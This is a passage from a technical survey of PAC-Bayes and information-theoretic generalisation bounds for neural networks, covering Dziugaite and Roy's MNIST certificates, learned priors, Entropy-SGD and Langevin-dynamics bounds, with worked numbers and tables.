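The method breaks down for large networks, mainly because of step 2. Dziugaite and Roy point out that a single weight in a heavily overparametrised network often has a negligible effect on the training error. If scrambling any one weight changes no classifications, step 2 returns a huge variance for every weight, and step 3 shrinks them all by the same factor. Testing weights one at a time does not show which groups of weights matter together, so the resulting widths are nearly equal and the advantage of separate widths is lost.

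### Optimising the bound on MNIST

Dziugaite and Roy replaced the weight-by-weight search with gradient descent on the bound itself. They turned MNIST into a two-class problem, digits 0 to 4 against digits 5 to 9, with 55,000 training images. They trained fully connected networks with SGD for 20 passes through the data, which brought the training error to 0.2% or less. Starting from those weights, they then adjusted a mean $w_i$ and a variance $s_i$ for every weight to minimise

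$$\mathbb{E}_{v \sim Q}[J(v)] + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q \Vert P) + 2\ln j + \ln\frac{\pi^2 n}{6\delta}}{2(n-1)}}.$$

Here $J$ is the logistic loss in bits, $Q$ is the Gaussian with means $w_i$ and variances $s_i$, and $P$ is a Gaussian centred on the random starting weights $w_0$ with the same variance $\lambda$ in every direction. The permitted values of $\lambda$ are $0.1\,e^{-j/100}$ for $j = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$, and the bound for the $j$-th value may fail with probability at most $6\delta/(\pi^2 j^2)$.

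Each step draws one noisy copy of the weights and follows the gradient of the objective at that copy. Dziugaite and Roy ran 200,000 such steps. They used the square-root form of the bound for training because it still has a useful slope when the bound is above 1, where the binary-KL form is flat. They used the binary-KL form for the final certificate. The training error of $Q$ is an average over infinitely many networks, so they estimated it from 150,000 draws and added a small margin for sampling error. The certificates hold with probability 0.965.

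Centring the prior on $w_0$ instead of zero greatly improved the bounds. The hidden units of a layer can be listed in any order without changing the function, so many distant points in weight space represent the same network. Random initialisation selects one of these orderings, and SGD is unlikely to leave it. A prior centred on zero does not favour any ordering. Spreading $Q$ evenly over every ordering could in principle compensate for this, lowering the KL divergence by at most $\ln(600!)$, or about 3,240, for 600 hidden units. But Dziugaite and Roy found no tractable way to calculate the actual reduction.

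The errors in this table are those of the stochastic networks:

| Hidden units per layer | Weights | KL divergence | Training error | Test error | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 471,000 | 5,144 | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.161 |
| 1,200 | 943,000 | 5,977 | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.179 |
| 300, 300 | 326,000 | 5,791 | 0.027 | 0.034 | 0.170 |
| 600, 600 | 832,000 | 6,534 | 0.028 | 0.033 | 0.186 |
| 1,200, 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 0.029 | 0.035 | 0.223 |
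| 600, 600, 600 | 1,193,000 | 7,861 | 0.027 | 0.032 | 0.201 |
| 600 (random labels) | 472,000 | 201,131 | 0.112 | 0.503 | 1.352 |

For the first row, adding the small logarithmic terms to 5,144 and dividing by 54,999 gives 0.094. The largest $p$ for which $\mathrm{kl}(0.028 \Vert p)$ stays within 0.094 is 0.161, which matches the table. The square-root form would have given $0.028 + \sqrt{0.094/2}$, or about 0.245, which is about eight percentage points higher.

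All six certificates for true labels are well below the 0.5 error rate of random guessing. They also grow slowly with network size. Going from two layers of 300 units to two layers of 1,200 multiplies the number of weights by seven but raises the certificate only from 0.170 to 0.223. For comparison, Dziugaite and Roy evaluated a bound based on the path norm, which multiplies the absolute weights along each route from an input to the output and adds up the products. During ordinary training, that bound became vacuous within a fraction of the first pass through the data.

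The certificates are still loose. The stochastic networks misclassify about 3.5% of the test images. For the network in the first row, a certificate computed from the 10,000 test images would be about 4%, a quarter of its PAC-Bayes certificate.

For random labels, the 1.352 is the square-root term alone, without the training error. The binary-KL form, which can never exceed 1, gives 0.989. Both are vacuous, as any valid bound must be here, but the optimiser also performed poorly. With a training error of 0.112, the theorem requires a KL divergence of at least about 18,800 on nearly all training sets, and the run ended at 201,131. Letting the training error rise to one half and bringing the KL divergence down almost to zero would have given a tighter bound. A high certificate can therefore mean that the search failed to find a better $Q$ that does exist.

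### Entropy-SGD and the moving prior

Dziugaite and Roy searched for a broad region only after SGD had finished. Pratik Chaudhari and colleagues had designed an algorithm, Entropy-SGD, that searches for one during training. Instead of minimising the loss $J$, it maximises the *local entropy*

$$F(w) = \ln \int \exp\left(-\beta J(w') - \frac{\beta\gamma}{2}\lVert w' - w\rVert^2\right) dw'.$$

The integral is large when many points near $w$ have a low loss, and the constant $\gamma$ determines how near they have to be.

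Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Entropy-SGD optimizes the prior of a PAC-Bayes bound*, showed that this objective is a PAC-Bayes bound in another form. The derivation is short:

1. Apart from a constant, $F(w)$ equals $\ln \mathbb{E}_{w' \sim P}[e^{-\beta J(w')}]$, where $P$ is a Gaussian centred on $w$ with variance $1/(\beta\gamma)$.
2. For a fixed $P$, a linear PAC-Bayes bound is smallest when $Q$ minimises $\beta J(Q) + \mathrm{KL}(Q \Vert P)$, where $J(Q)$ is the average loss over $Q$. The minimiser is the Gibbs posterior, and the minimum is $-\ln \mathbb{E}_{w' \sim P}[e^{-\beta J(w')}]$. (This is the change-of-measure inequality from the proof of the theorem, which holds with equality for the Gibbs posterior.)
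3. Raising $F(w)$ therefore lowers the bound, and it does so by moving $w$, the centre of the prior.

The theorem doesn't allow step 3, because the prior must not depend on the training data. In practice, with the noise setting that Chaudhari and colleagues suggested for MNIST, Entropy-SGD quickly reached zero training error on random labels, so the apparent guarantee was false.

The repair is to limit how much the prior can depend on any single example. A randomised procedure is *$\varepsilon$-differentially private* if changing one training example changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$. Dziugaite and Roy had proved, in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (2018), that one may learn such a prior from the same data used to evaluate the bound. In the version they used for Entropy-SGD, the binary-KL bound becomes

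$$\mathrm{kl}\left(\hat L(Q) \Vert L(Q)\right) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q \Vert P) + \ln 2\sqrt n + 2\max\left\{\ln\frac{3}{\delta},\, n\varepsilon^2\right\}}{n}.$$

Dziugaite and Roy added Langevin noise to the updates of $w$ to make the prior differentially private, and called the resulting algorithm Entropy-SGLD. On 60,000 MNIST images they set $\varepsilon$ to about 0.033, which raises the bound as much as adding 128 to the KL divergence would. For a convolutional network on the two-class task, the certificate was about 3% and the test error about 2%. Entropy-SGLD did not overfit random labels even after thousands of passes.

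This is far tighter than 16%, but it depends on an assumption nobody can check. The privacy guarantee applies to the distribution that the Langevin process approaches in the long run, and Dziugaite and Roy could not measure how close their runs had come. They ran the process long past the point where it appeared to have settled, and described the certificates as optimistic. The noise also hurt accuracy. On the ordinary ten-class task, networks with this level of privacy had test errors of 3% to 8%, roughly five to ten times the best results. (Certificates for networks trained by plain Langevin dynamics come later, with the bounds set by the temperature.)

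### Learning the prior on part of the data

Splitting the training data is a simpler way to keep the theorem valid. One part determines the centre of the prior, the posterior uses all the data, and the bound counts errors only on the examples that the prior did not use.

Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, tried this alongside priors centred on random weights, using the standard ten-class tasks. They also changed the training objective. Write $K$ for the right-hand side of Maurer's inequality. Their main objective comes from the bound

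$$L(Q) \le \left(\sqrt{\hat L(Q) + \tfrac{K}{2}} + \sqrt{\tfrac{K}{2}}\right)^2,$$

which is tighter than the square-root form whenever it gives a value below 1/4. With a training error of 0.02 and $K = 0.002$, for instance, it gives 0.031 where the square-root form gives 0.052. For the final certificates they used the binary-KL form, as Dziugaite and Roy had.

The table shows the run with the lowest certificate for each combination of network and prior. The prior's test error is that of the single network at its centre.

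| Task and network | Centre of the prior | KL / n | Prior's test error | Stochastic network's test error | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | random weights | 0.138 | 0.879 | 0.092 | 0.316 |
| MNIST, fully connected | trained on 50% of the data | 0.001 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.028 |
| MNIST, convolutional | random weights | 0.104 | 0.948 | 0.051 | 0.217 |
| MNIST, convolutional | trained on 50% of the data | 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.016 |
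| CIFAR10, 15 layers | trained on 70% of the data | 0.0003 | 0.149 | 0.148 | 0.167 |

A learned prior cuts the certificate for the fully connected network from 31.6% to 2.8%. It also improves the network itself, because minimising the bound no longer holds the weights close to a random starting point. With a random prior, the stochastic network's test error is 9.2%, while ordinary training of the same architecture gives 1.5%.

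Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020) reached similar numbers in *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* and gave a theoretical reason to use data in the prior. For a linear PAC-Bayes bound, the best prior that ignores the sample is the average of $Q$ over random draws of the training set. Nobody can compute this "oracle" prior, because it requires the true data distribution. They constructed a problem in which the oracle prior gives a vacuous bound but a prior that uses some of the data gives a nonvacuous one.

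One example is a linear classifier that makes one pass through 100 examples with step sizes 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Most input dimensions are pure noise, and each example leaves some of its noise in the weights, in proportion to the step size. The first 24 examples contribute 98% of the variance of this noise. With a prior chosen without the sample, which can't account for the noise, the bound exceeds 1, but a prior built from those 24 examples includes almost all of it, and the bound on the other 76 is about 0.15.

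SGD on real networks behaves similarly. Dziugaite and colleagues trained one network on all the data and another on a first portion of it, with the same starting weights and the same order of examples. The more data the two runs shared, the closer their final weights were. Centring the prior on the second network and $Q$ on the first gave a bound of about 11% on MNIST. The best published bound, which came from compressing the network, was 46%. The bound was looser when they trained further, to a lower training error, because the extra steps moved the weights in ways the prior could not predict.

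They also minimised the bound directly, as Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues did. With a random prior, a fully connected network on MNIST had a certificate of 0.303 and a test error of 0.116. With a prior trained on 70% of the data, these fell to 0.031 and 0.022. For a 20-layer network on CIFAR10, the certificate was about 0.23 and the test error about 0.2, compared with a test error of 0.16 for ordinary SGD.

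The figure of 0.303 also casts doubt on an earlier preprint by Omar Rivasplata and colleagues, which reported a certificate of 0.023 for the same architecture with a random prior. Dziugaite and colleagues could not reproduce that result, even after corresponding with Rivasplata's group. The later paper by Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues reports 0.316 for this setting, so the earlier figure was almost certainly wrong.

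### The comparison with a held-out test set

In the rows of the last table with learned priors, the KL divergence is almost zero and the stochastic network is hardly better than the prior. Nearly all the learning happened while training the prior, so the bound is mostly a test of the result on fresh examples, which can be done without PAC-Bayes. *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (Picard-Weibel, 2025) calls the approach "an unduly complex way to get test bounds" and adds that other test bounds are tighter.

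*PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) proposes comparing the PAC-Bayes certificate with the bound obtained by measuring the error of the network at the centre of the prior on the held-back data and applying Hoeffding's inequality. If the certificate is not clearly better than this bound, it shows only that the prior already had a low error, "which is no explanation for generalization at all".

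The 15-layer network on CIFAR10 fails this test. Its prior used 35,000 images and left 15,000 for the bound. If the prior's error on those 15,000 was close to its test error of 14.9%, Hoeffding's inequality would certify about 16.0% at the same confidence, which is lower than the PAC-Bayes certificate of 16.7%.

The certificate is worse when the posterior learns something beyond the prior. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR10, using half the data to train a prior with a test error of 25.2%. One of their objectives reduced the error to 23.1% but gave a certificate of 37.3%. Another gave an error of 25.4% and a certificate of 29.0%.

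Dziugaite and colleagues reply that held-out bounds and bounds with a learned prior serve different purposes. In a held-out bound, the learner never uses the held-out examples. With a learned prior, $Q$ depends on the whole sample, and the bound measures how far the examples not used to learn the prior moved the weights. They accept that anyone who only wants a tight estimate of the error should train on most of the data and keep a small fraction for an ordinary test. But a bound with a learned prior could connect generalisation to the stability of SGD, which a test result can't do because it only measures how well the network generalises.

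This reply is convincing for their 11% bound on MNIST, where $Q$ is centred on the weights that SGD reached with all the data. The KL divergence then measures how well an early portion of the data predicts the final weights, which is a real property of SGD. The reply is much less convincing for certificates where $Q$ barely differs from $P$. Even the MNIST bound explains only why the later part of training did no harm, not why the prior generalised.

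PAC-Bayes and test-set bounds have been compared directly only in a very simple setting. In *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, Foong and colleagues (2021) used data sets of around 30 examples, which should favour PAC-Bayes because setting examples aside for testing harms learning most when data are scarce. On synthetic one-dimensional classification tasks, they optimised both the prior and the form of the bound for tightness. The PAC-Bayes bounds were competitive with the commonly used Chernoff test-set bound, but the sharpest test-set bounds still gave better guarantees.

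### Random priors after 2021

The objection does not apply to certificates with a random prior, because all the learning then counts towards the KL divergence. These certificates have hardly improved, though. In *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025) followed the gradient of the binary-KL bound itself instead of a looser formula. They also corrected for the difference between the smooth training loss and the number of errors. Their best certificate for the fully connected network on MNIST was 0.315, essentially the same as that of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues. Three different training objectives all gave this value once they tuned the weight on the KL term, so the choice of objective no longer limits these certificates.

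On CIFAR10, a four-layer network of only 9,946 weights had an error certificate of 0.738. Guessing among ten classes gives an error of 0.9, so the certificate is barely informative, and the network's training error was already about 0.59. A version with 315,722 weights had a slightly worse certificate, 0.758, and networks of nine or more layers had vacuous certificates with random priors. García-Pérez and colleagues attribute the weak certificates to the KL term, which they say grows with the number of weights even when far fewer directions matter. They think it very unlikely that PAC-Bayes in its present form will explain why deep learning works. Compressing the network first is a way around this problem, discussed in the section on simple functions.

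The choice of formula for the bound makes a modest difference. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) compares several formulas on language models that serve as judges in safety oversight. The tightest was a generalised form of a bound by Olivier Catoni. Two others were looser by about 0.015 on average, and another two by about 0.069. By comparison, replacing a random prior with a learned one lowered the MNIST certificate by 0.29.

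### What the search found near the SGD solution

The 2017 certificates with random priors remain the clearest evidence that trained networks lie in broad regions of low error. Dziugaite and Roy let the centre of $Q$ move away from the SGD solution while optimising the bound, so it could have ended up in an unrelated part of weight space. To check, they drew 10,000 samples from each final $Q$ and measured how far the samples and the SGD solution were from its centre, relative to its width in each direction. For true labels, no sample was closer to the centre than the SGD solution, so the certified region contains the weights that SGD found. For random labels, the centre moved a long way.

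However, the second optimiser found the region, over 200,000 steps with an objective that explicitly rewards breadth. The theorem holds for any training method, so the certificate shows that a good region exists around this particular solution, but not that SGD must end up in one. Dziugaite and Roy's working hypothesis was that SGD finds good solutions only when a large volume of nearly equally good ones surrounds them. They suspected that this may require labels with almost no noise, and left open whether SGD reliably finds such regions.

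## The case for training noise: bounds that add up over the steps

When gradient descent adds noise at every step, we can bound how much the final weights depend on the training set without knowing what kind of minimum they reach. Each step of Langevin dynamics combines a gradient computed from the data with random noise that is independent of the data. The noise partly hides the gradient, so each step passes only a limited amount of information from the data to the weights. Adding up these amounts gives a bound on the KL divergence.

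The posterior $Q$ is now the distribution of the final weights when the algorithm is run on the same data with fresh noise each time. The bounds therefore apply, on average over the noise, to the network that training returns, with no need to perturb it afterwards.

### The cost of one step

Suppose two noisy runs are at the same point in weight space. The real run follows the gradient $g$, and a comparison run follows some other vector $g'$. After one step, the weights of each run have a Gaussian distribution with variance $2\eta/\beta$ in every direction, and the centres of the two Gaussians are a distance $\eta\lVert g-g'\rVert$ apart. For Gaussians of equal width, the KL divergence is the squared distance divided by twice the variance:

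$$\frac{\eta^2\lVert g-g'\rVert^2}{2\cdot 2\eta/\beta} = \frac{\beta\eta}{4}\lVert g-g'\rVert^2.$$

The chain rule extends this to a run of $N$ steps. The probability density of a whole path is the product of the densities of its steps, so the logarithm of the ratio between two path densities is a sum. Averaging over the real run's noise gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q \Vert P) \le \sum_{t=1}^{N} \frac{\beta\eta_t}{4}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert g_t-g'_t\rVert^2\right],$$

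where $P$ is the distribution of the comparison run's final weights. The right-hand side is the KL divergence between the two distributions over paths. Discarding everything except the final weights can only lower it. Both gradients are evaluated at the real run's current weights, so the comparison run amounts to a series of predictions, each made from the real path so far. Errors in these predictions add up, but they do not compound.

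### Comparison with a random walk

*Generalization Error Bounds for Noisy, Iterative Algorithms* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2018) introduced this step-by-step accounting. Its comparison run in effect has no gradient ($g'=0$), so $P$ is a random walk from the starting weights. The paper also replaces the norm of the actual gradient with $L$, the largest value it could take. The result covers any output computed from the path, such as an average of the last few iterates, if the choice of batches does not depend on the weights.

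With $\beta = 5{,}000$, a step size of 0.01 and a squared gradient norm of 1, the noise added to each weight at each step has a standard deviation of 0.002, while the gradient moves the weight vector a distance of 0.01. This shift of five standard deviations adds $5^2/2 = 12.5$ to the KL divergence at each step, for a total of 125,000 after 10,000 steps. With 50,000 training examples, both forms of the PAC-Bayes bound are then vacuous. The square-root form allows a gap of 1.12 between training and test error, and the binary-KL form allows a test error of 0.92 even if the training error is zero.

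The calculation does show how noise limits memorisation. Fitting 50,000 labels set by fair coin tosses requires a KL divergence of at least about 34,650 on nearly all training sets. At 12.5 per step, a run needs at least 2,772 steps to reach that. With $\beta = 40$, each step contributes only 0.1, so the minimum rises to 346,500 steps, whether the run ends in a flat minimum or a sharp one. The original 10,000 steps would then have a KL of just 1,000, for an allowance of 0.10. But so much noise may also prevent the network from fitting the true labels.

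### Averages over training sets

Pensia and colleagues stated their result in terms of *mutual information*, a measure of how much the final weights $W$ reveal about the training set $S$. It equals the average of $\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P)$ over random training sets when $P$ is the oracle prior, the average of $Q$ over those sets. Haghifam, Negrea and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpened Generalization Bounds based on Conditional Mutual Information*, credit the basic bound to Russo and Zou and to Xu and Raginsky. For an error rate, it is

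$$\mathbb{E}\left[L(W)-\hat L(W)\right] \le \sqrt{\frac{I(W;S)}{2n}}.$$

Any fixed prior gives an upper limit on the mutual information $I(W;S)$, so the same sum over steps can go into this formula or into a PAC-Bayes bound. A PAC-Bayes bound holds for the actual training set with probability $1-\delta$, whereas the mutual-information bound limits only the average gap over all possible training sets, and the gap on a particular set could be much larger. Pensia and colleagues also give a high-probability version, but it divides the information by the permitted failure probability, which multiplies it by 20 at 95% confidence. At the same confidence, PAC-Bayes only adds $\ln(1/\delta)$, or about 3 nats.

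### Predicting the gradient from other examples

A large gradient can depend very little on the particular training set. Early in training, nearly any sample of handwritten digits would push the weights in much the same direction. The comparison with a random walk makes the bound larger because of this shared push, even though fresh data would produce the same push.

Negrea, Haghifam and colleagues (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD via Data-Dependent Estimates*, therefore let the comparison run use $m$ randomly chosen training examples to predict the real gradient. The KL added by each step then depends on how much gradients differ between examples, which they call *incoherence*. As with any prior learned on part of the data, only the other $n-m$ examples count, and the bound on the average gap becomes $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2(n-m)}$. They found that holding out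 a single example works best.

In the example above, suppose each step uses the full gradient, and the squared distance between a single example's gradient and the average of the others is 100. Single gradients are usually much larger than their average because they partly cancel when averaged. Leaving out one example changes the full gradient by only $1/n$ of the difference between that example's gradient and the average of the others. Over 10,000 steps the KL is 0.005, and the bound on the gap is $\sqrt{0.005/2} = 0.05$, compared with 1.12 for the random walk.

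Small batches undo much of this gain. With batches of 100, the held-out example appears in about 20 of the 10,000 steps. The comparison run uses the same batches, so the other steps add nothing to the total. When the example does appear, it makes up a hundredth of the batch, instead of a fifty-thousandth of the full training set. Each appearance adds 0.125, so the total is 2.5 and the bound is back at 1.12.

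Part of the problem is that the comparison run is given the exact steps that used the held-out example. Bu, Zou and Veeravalli (2019), in *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error*, had also measured the information about one example at a time, but their bound contains the worst-case gradient $L$. Negrea and colleagues argue that for deep networks this constant is so large, or even infinite, that any bound containing it is vacuous.

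### Replacing one example

*Stability* arguments also use the effect of a single example. If replacing any one training example changes the expected loss on every possible input by at most $\varepsilon$, the average gap is at most $\varepsilon$. Mou, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization Bounds of SGLD for Non-convex Learning*, explain why noise helps. If a loss surface has two valleys separated by a ridge, a tiny change in the data can send a noiseless run that comes close to the ridge into the other valley. With noise, the run may enter either valley, and the change only slightly alters the odds.

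For full gradients, the rate follows from the cost of one step. Let $L$ now be the largest possible difference between the gradients of two examples, and let $\tau$ be the sum of the step sizes, which is 100 in the running example. Replacing one example changes the gradient by at most $L/n$, so the KL divergence between the two runs is at most $\beta\tau L^2/4n^2$. For a loss between 0 and 1, the change in expected loss is at most the square root of half the KL. Hence

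$$\text{average gap} \le \frac{L}{n}\sqrt{\frac{\beta\tau}{8}},$$

which is $0.005L$ in the example. Mou and colleagues obtain the same rate, $L\sqrt{\beta\tau}/n$, using a different distance between distributions.

They extend it to steps that use one randomly drawn example, with a condition on the step size. Once $\beta\eta L^2$ is below $\ln 2$, the noise is large enough to make it hard to tell whether a given step used the replaced example. The $k_0$ steps before that add $2k_0/n$ to the bound. With $\beta = 5{,}000$, $\eta = 0.01$ and $L = 1$, $\beta\eta L^2$ is 50, so every step counts toward $k_0$ and the bound reaches 1 after half a pass through the data.

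Their second theorem, a PAC-Bayes bound, has the slower rate $\sqrt{\beta\tau/n}$, but it holds with high probability and uses the actual gradients along the training path. With weight decay, the contributions of earlier steps fade.

Li, Luo and Qiao (2019), in *On Generalization Error Bounds of Noisy Gradient Methods for Non-Convex Learning*, combined the advantages of the two theorems. Their comparison run replaces one example with a blank that has no gradient. For full gradients and a loss between 0 and 1, they bound the average gap by

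$$\frac{\sqrt 2}{n}\sqrt{\beta\sum_{t}\eta_t\, G_t},$$

where $G_t$ is the average squared gradient norm of single examples at step $t$. The bound keeps the fast rate in $n$ without a worst-case constant. For small batches the leading constant rises from 1.4 to about 4.1, and the proof needs $\beta\eta L^2 \le 1/100$, with $L$ again the largest possible gradient. With $L=1$ and a step size of 0.01, this means $\beta \le 1$. Li and colleagues show that one can relax the condition by clipping large gradients or accepting a larger constant.

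| Comparison run | Order of the bound | Gradient that counts | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gradient | $\sqrt{\beta\tau/n}$ | Largest possible | Average |
| Fixed Gaussian | $\sqrt{\beta\tau/n}$, with old steps fading under weight decay | Actual batch gradient | Probability $1-\delta$ |
| One example replaced | $\sqrt{\beta\tau}/n$ for small enough steps | Largest possible difference | Average |
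| One example blanked out | $\sqrt{\beta\tau}/n$ for small enough steps | Actual gradients of single examples | Average |
| Gradient predicted from the other $n-1$ examples | $\sqrt{\beta\tau/bn}$ for batches of size $b$ | Actual disagreement between examples | Average |

### Measurements on real networks

Mou and colleagues hoped that training time would explain why networks generalise from true labels and not from random ones, since random labels take longer to fit. But Zhang, Bengio and colleagues had found only a small difference in training time, and the bounds grow only with the square root of that time. Tripling the number of steps would raise the bound by a factor of 1.7, which is far too little to separate the two cases, so the size of the gradients would have to account for the rest.

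Li and colleagues tested this on 10,000 MNIST images, replacing varying shares of the labels with random ones. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 512 units using full gradients. The noise added at each step had a standard deviation of 0.2 times the step size, which makes $\beta\eta$ equal to 50, as in the running example. A larger share of random labels raised both the actual gap and the bound, and their curves had similar shapes, though the bound was well above the gap. Li and colleagues kept the noise low and the dataset small because fitting random labels became very slow with more noise, as the theory predicts.

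On all 60,000 images with true labels, the bound was below 1, but training stopped at 90% accuracy because full gradients took so long to compute. For small batches, the bounds again ranked the runs correctly on MNIST and CIFAR10, but their values exceeded 1 and the step sizes were larger than the theorem permits. A further run with clipped gradients met all the theorem's conditions and preserved the ranking. The sum of squared gradients therefore separates true labels from random ones, but nobody has turned it into a useful guarantee for a well-trained network in this way.

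Negrea and colleagues measured incoherence on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR10. Its square was between 100 and 10,000 times smaller than the squared gradient norm. The bound improves by less than this suggests, because with one example held out it no longer divides by $n$. Still, in simulations it was clearly tighter than the PAC-Bayes bound of Mou and colleagues and stayed below 1 for many more passes through the data. (The main text gives half the correct KL per step, though a worked example in the appendix has it right, so the plotted bounds may be too low by a factor of 1.4.)

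The networks in these tests were reasonably accurate. A convolutional network on MNIST had a final training error of 1.81% and a test error of 2.03%. On CIFAR10 the errors were 6.9% and 29.9%, a gap of 23 percentage points. Negrea and colleagues also compared two noise schedules on MNIST. After five passes, the schedule with less noise had a training error of 3.21% and a gap of 0.9 points, and the one with more noise had a training error of 5.18% and a gap of 0.16 points. The extra noise shrank the gap, as the bounds predict, but raised the test error by more than a point.

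### Why the sum keeps growing

Every term in the sum is zero or positive, so longer training never lowers the sum. The sum covers the whole path, and someone who saw all of it could average out the noise over thousands of steps. But the final weights alone may retain little trace of the early steps.

The growth continues even after a run has settled into a minimum, because noise keeps pushing the weights away and the gradient pulls them back. For a quadratic loss whose Hessian has trace $T$, the average squared gradient settles at $T/\beta$, so every further step adds $\eta T/4$ when the run is compared with the random walk. This is about 10 per step for a step size of 0.01 and the trace of about 4,100 that Zhang, Li and Ju measured on CIFAR10.

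Haghifam and colleagues slow the bound's growth by making the comparison run depend on the path so far. The comparison run is given two candidates for the held-out example and uses the path to infer which one the real run is using. Once the path identifies the right candidate, the comparison run can copy the real gradient exactly, and later steps add nothing to the bound. In experiments, this bound was tighter than those of Negrea and colleagues and of Li and colleagues, especially late in training, and did not exceed 1 even when the network overfitted severely. However, the bound can stop growing and still not guarantee a small gap, because the choice between two candidates carries at most $\ln 2$ nats of information, and a KL of that size gives a bound of 1.18 in their formula. The bound is useful only if the gradients shrink before the path identifies the candidate.

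The other approach is to track only the current weights. In continuous time, and under suitable conditions, the KL divergence between the current weights of two runs obeys

$$\frac{d\,\mathrm{KL}}{dt} \le -a\,\mathrm{KL} + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert g-g'\rVert^2\right].$$

The last term measures new information from the data. The term with $a$ represents forgetting, as noise blurs the difference between the two runs. If the gradient difference stays bounded, the KL levels off at $\beta\lVert g-g'\rVert^2/2a$, which is smaller when the forgetting rate $a$ is larger.

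The PAC-Bayes theorem of Mou and colleagues measures the KL from a fixed Gaussian, and $a$ is half the weight-decay coefficient $\lambda$. Forgetting can be fast, but the full gradient counts as new information. With a squared gradient norm of 1, $\beta = 5{,}000$ and a common weight decay of 0.0005, the KL levels off at 10 million. Reducing it to 1,000 would require a weight decay of 5, which at a step size of 0.01 shrinks every weight by 5% per step.

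When the two runs use datasets that differ in one example, the gradient difference is tiny, but the known forgetting rate is tiny too. For a loss between 0 and $C$ with weight decay, Li and colleagues prove a rate of $\lambda e^{-8\beta C}$. With $\beta = 5{,}000$ and $C = 1$, the exponential factor is $e^{-40{,}000}$, so the bound would keep growing throughout any realistic training time.

Farghly and Rebeschini (2021), in *Time-independent Generalization Bounds for SGLD in Non-convex Settings*, do not require the loss to be bounded. They assume that it is *smooth*, meaning its gradient changes at most $M$ times as fast as the weights, and *dissipative*, meaning that far from the origin, gradient steps pull the weights back toward it. Weight decay makes any loss with bounded gradients dissipative. They compare two runs on datasets that differ in one example. When a batch misses that example,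 the runs draw closer by a constant factor, and when a batch includes it, they move apart by a limited distance. These effects eventually balance and the bound stops growing, unless every batch is the full dataset.

For bounded gradients and weight decay, the bound shrinks like $1/n$ if the step size is proportional to $1/(n^2d)$, where $d$ is the number of weights. With 50,000 examples and a million weights, that factor is $4\times10^{-16}$. When $\lambda$ is below $M$, the constants include $\exp[2\beta L^2(M-\lambda)/\lambda^2]$, which is $e^{20{,}000}$ for $\beta = 5{,}000$, $L = M = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$. Stronger weight decay removes the exponential, but it also makes the training objective convex, so it has only one valley.

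Farghly and Rebeschini's bound also diverges as the step size shrinks, unless the gradients are assumed to be bounded. Futami and Fujisawa (2023), in *Time-Independent Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD*, removed this divergence by tracking the KL divergence between runs on two independent datasets. They assume smoothness, dissipativity, a Gaussian starting point and a $\beta$ above a certain minimum, which together imply a log-Sobolev inequality and hence a positive forgetting rate. For a loss with well-behaved tails, such as an error rate, their bound falls like $1/\sqrt n$ for any number of steps and any sufficiently small step size. Its constants still depend on $\beta$ and the number of weights.

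Negrea and colleagues suspect that SGLD in practice stops long before the effect of its starting point has faded. If so, results that rely on this fading may have little relevance to real training runs. The same doubt applies to bounds based on the Gibbs posterior.

### Curvature along the path

None of these bounds measures flatness at the final weights. Two runs with the same noise and the same gradient differences at each step get the same bound, even if one ends in a flat minimum and the other in a sharp one. Curvature can affect the bound indirectly, through the gradients. When the comparison is with the random walk, each step of a settled run adds $\eta T/4$, so the sum grows faster in a sharp region. Negrea and colleagues also note that their bound can be tied to a measure of flatness. But the sum depends on every region the run has passed through, so a late move to a flatter minimum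 does not cancel what has already accumulated.

These bounds give no guarantee for a run without noise, however flat its minimum. As $\beta$ grows, each step on which the two gradients differ adds more to the bound, and for plain gradient descent it adds an infinite amount. Extending the bounds to SGD without added noise requires a further argument.

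## The case for training noise: bounds set by the temperature

Bounds that add up the steps of a noisy run grow for as long as training continues. A second family of bounds starts from the distribution that Langevin dynamics settles into, where the inverse temperature $\beta$ and the training loss limit how far the weights can be from the prior. A short argument published in 2025 extends this limit to every moment of training, even long before the process settles.

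### The Gibbs posterior

In Langevin dynamics, the gradient pulls the weights downhill while the noise scatters them. Weight decay stops them from drifting away for ever. Let the prior $P$ be a Gaussian centred on zero with width $\sigma_P$, and add the weight-decay term $w/(\beta\sigma_P^2)$ to the gradient of the training loss $J$. In continuous time, the process then settles at the *Gibbs posterior*,

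$$G_\beta(w) = \frac{P(w)\,e^{-\beta J(w)}}{Z_\beta}, \qquad Z_\beta = \mathbb{E}_{w\sim P}\left[e^{-\beta J(w)}\right].$$

The constant $Z_\beta$ makes the probabilities add up to one. At $\beta = 0$ the Gibbs posterior is the prior, and as $\beta$ grows it concentrates on weights with the lowest loss. With $\beta = 5{,}000$, lowering the loss by 0.001 multiplies the density by $e^5$, or about 150.

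As in the analysis of Entropy-SGD, a linear PAC-Bayes bound is smallest when $Q$ minimises $\beta J(Q) + \mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P)$, where $J(Q)$ is the average training loss over $Q$. Taking logarithms in the definition of $G_\beta$ shows why the Gibbs posterior does this:

$$\beta J(Q) + \mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P) = \mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert G_\beta) - \ln Z_\beta.$$

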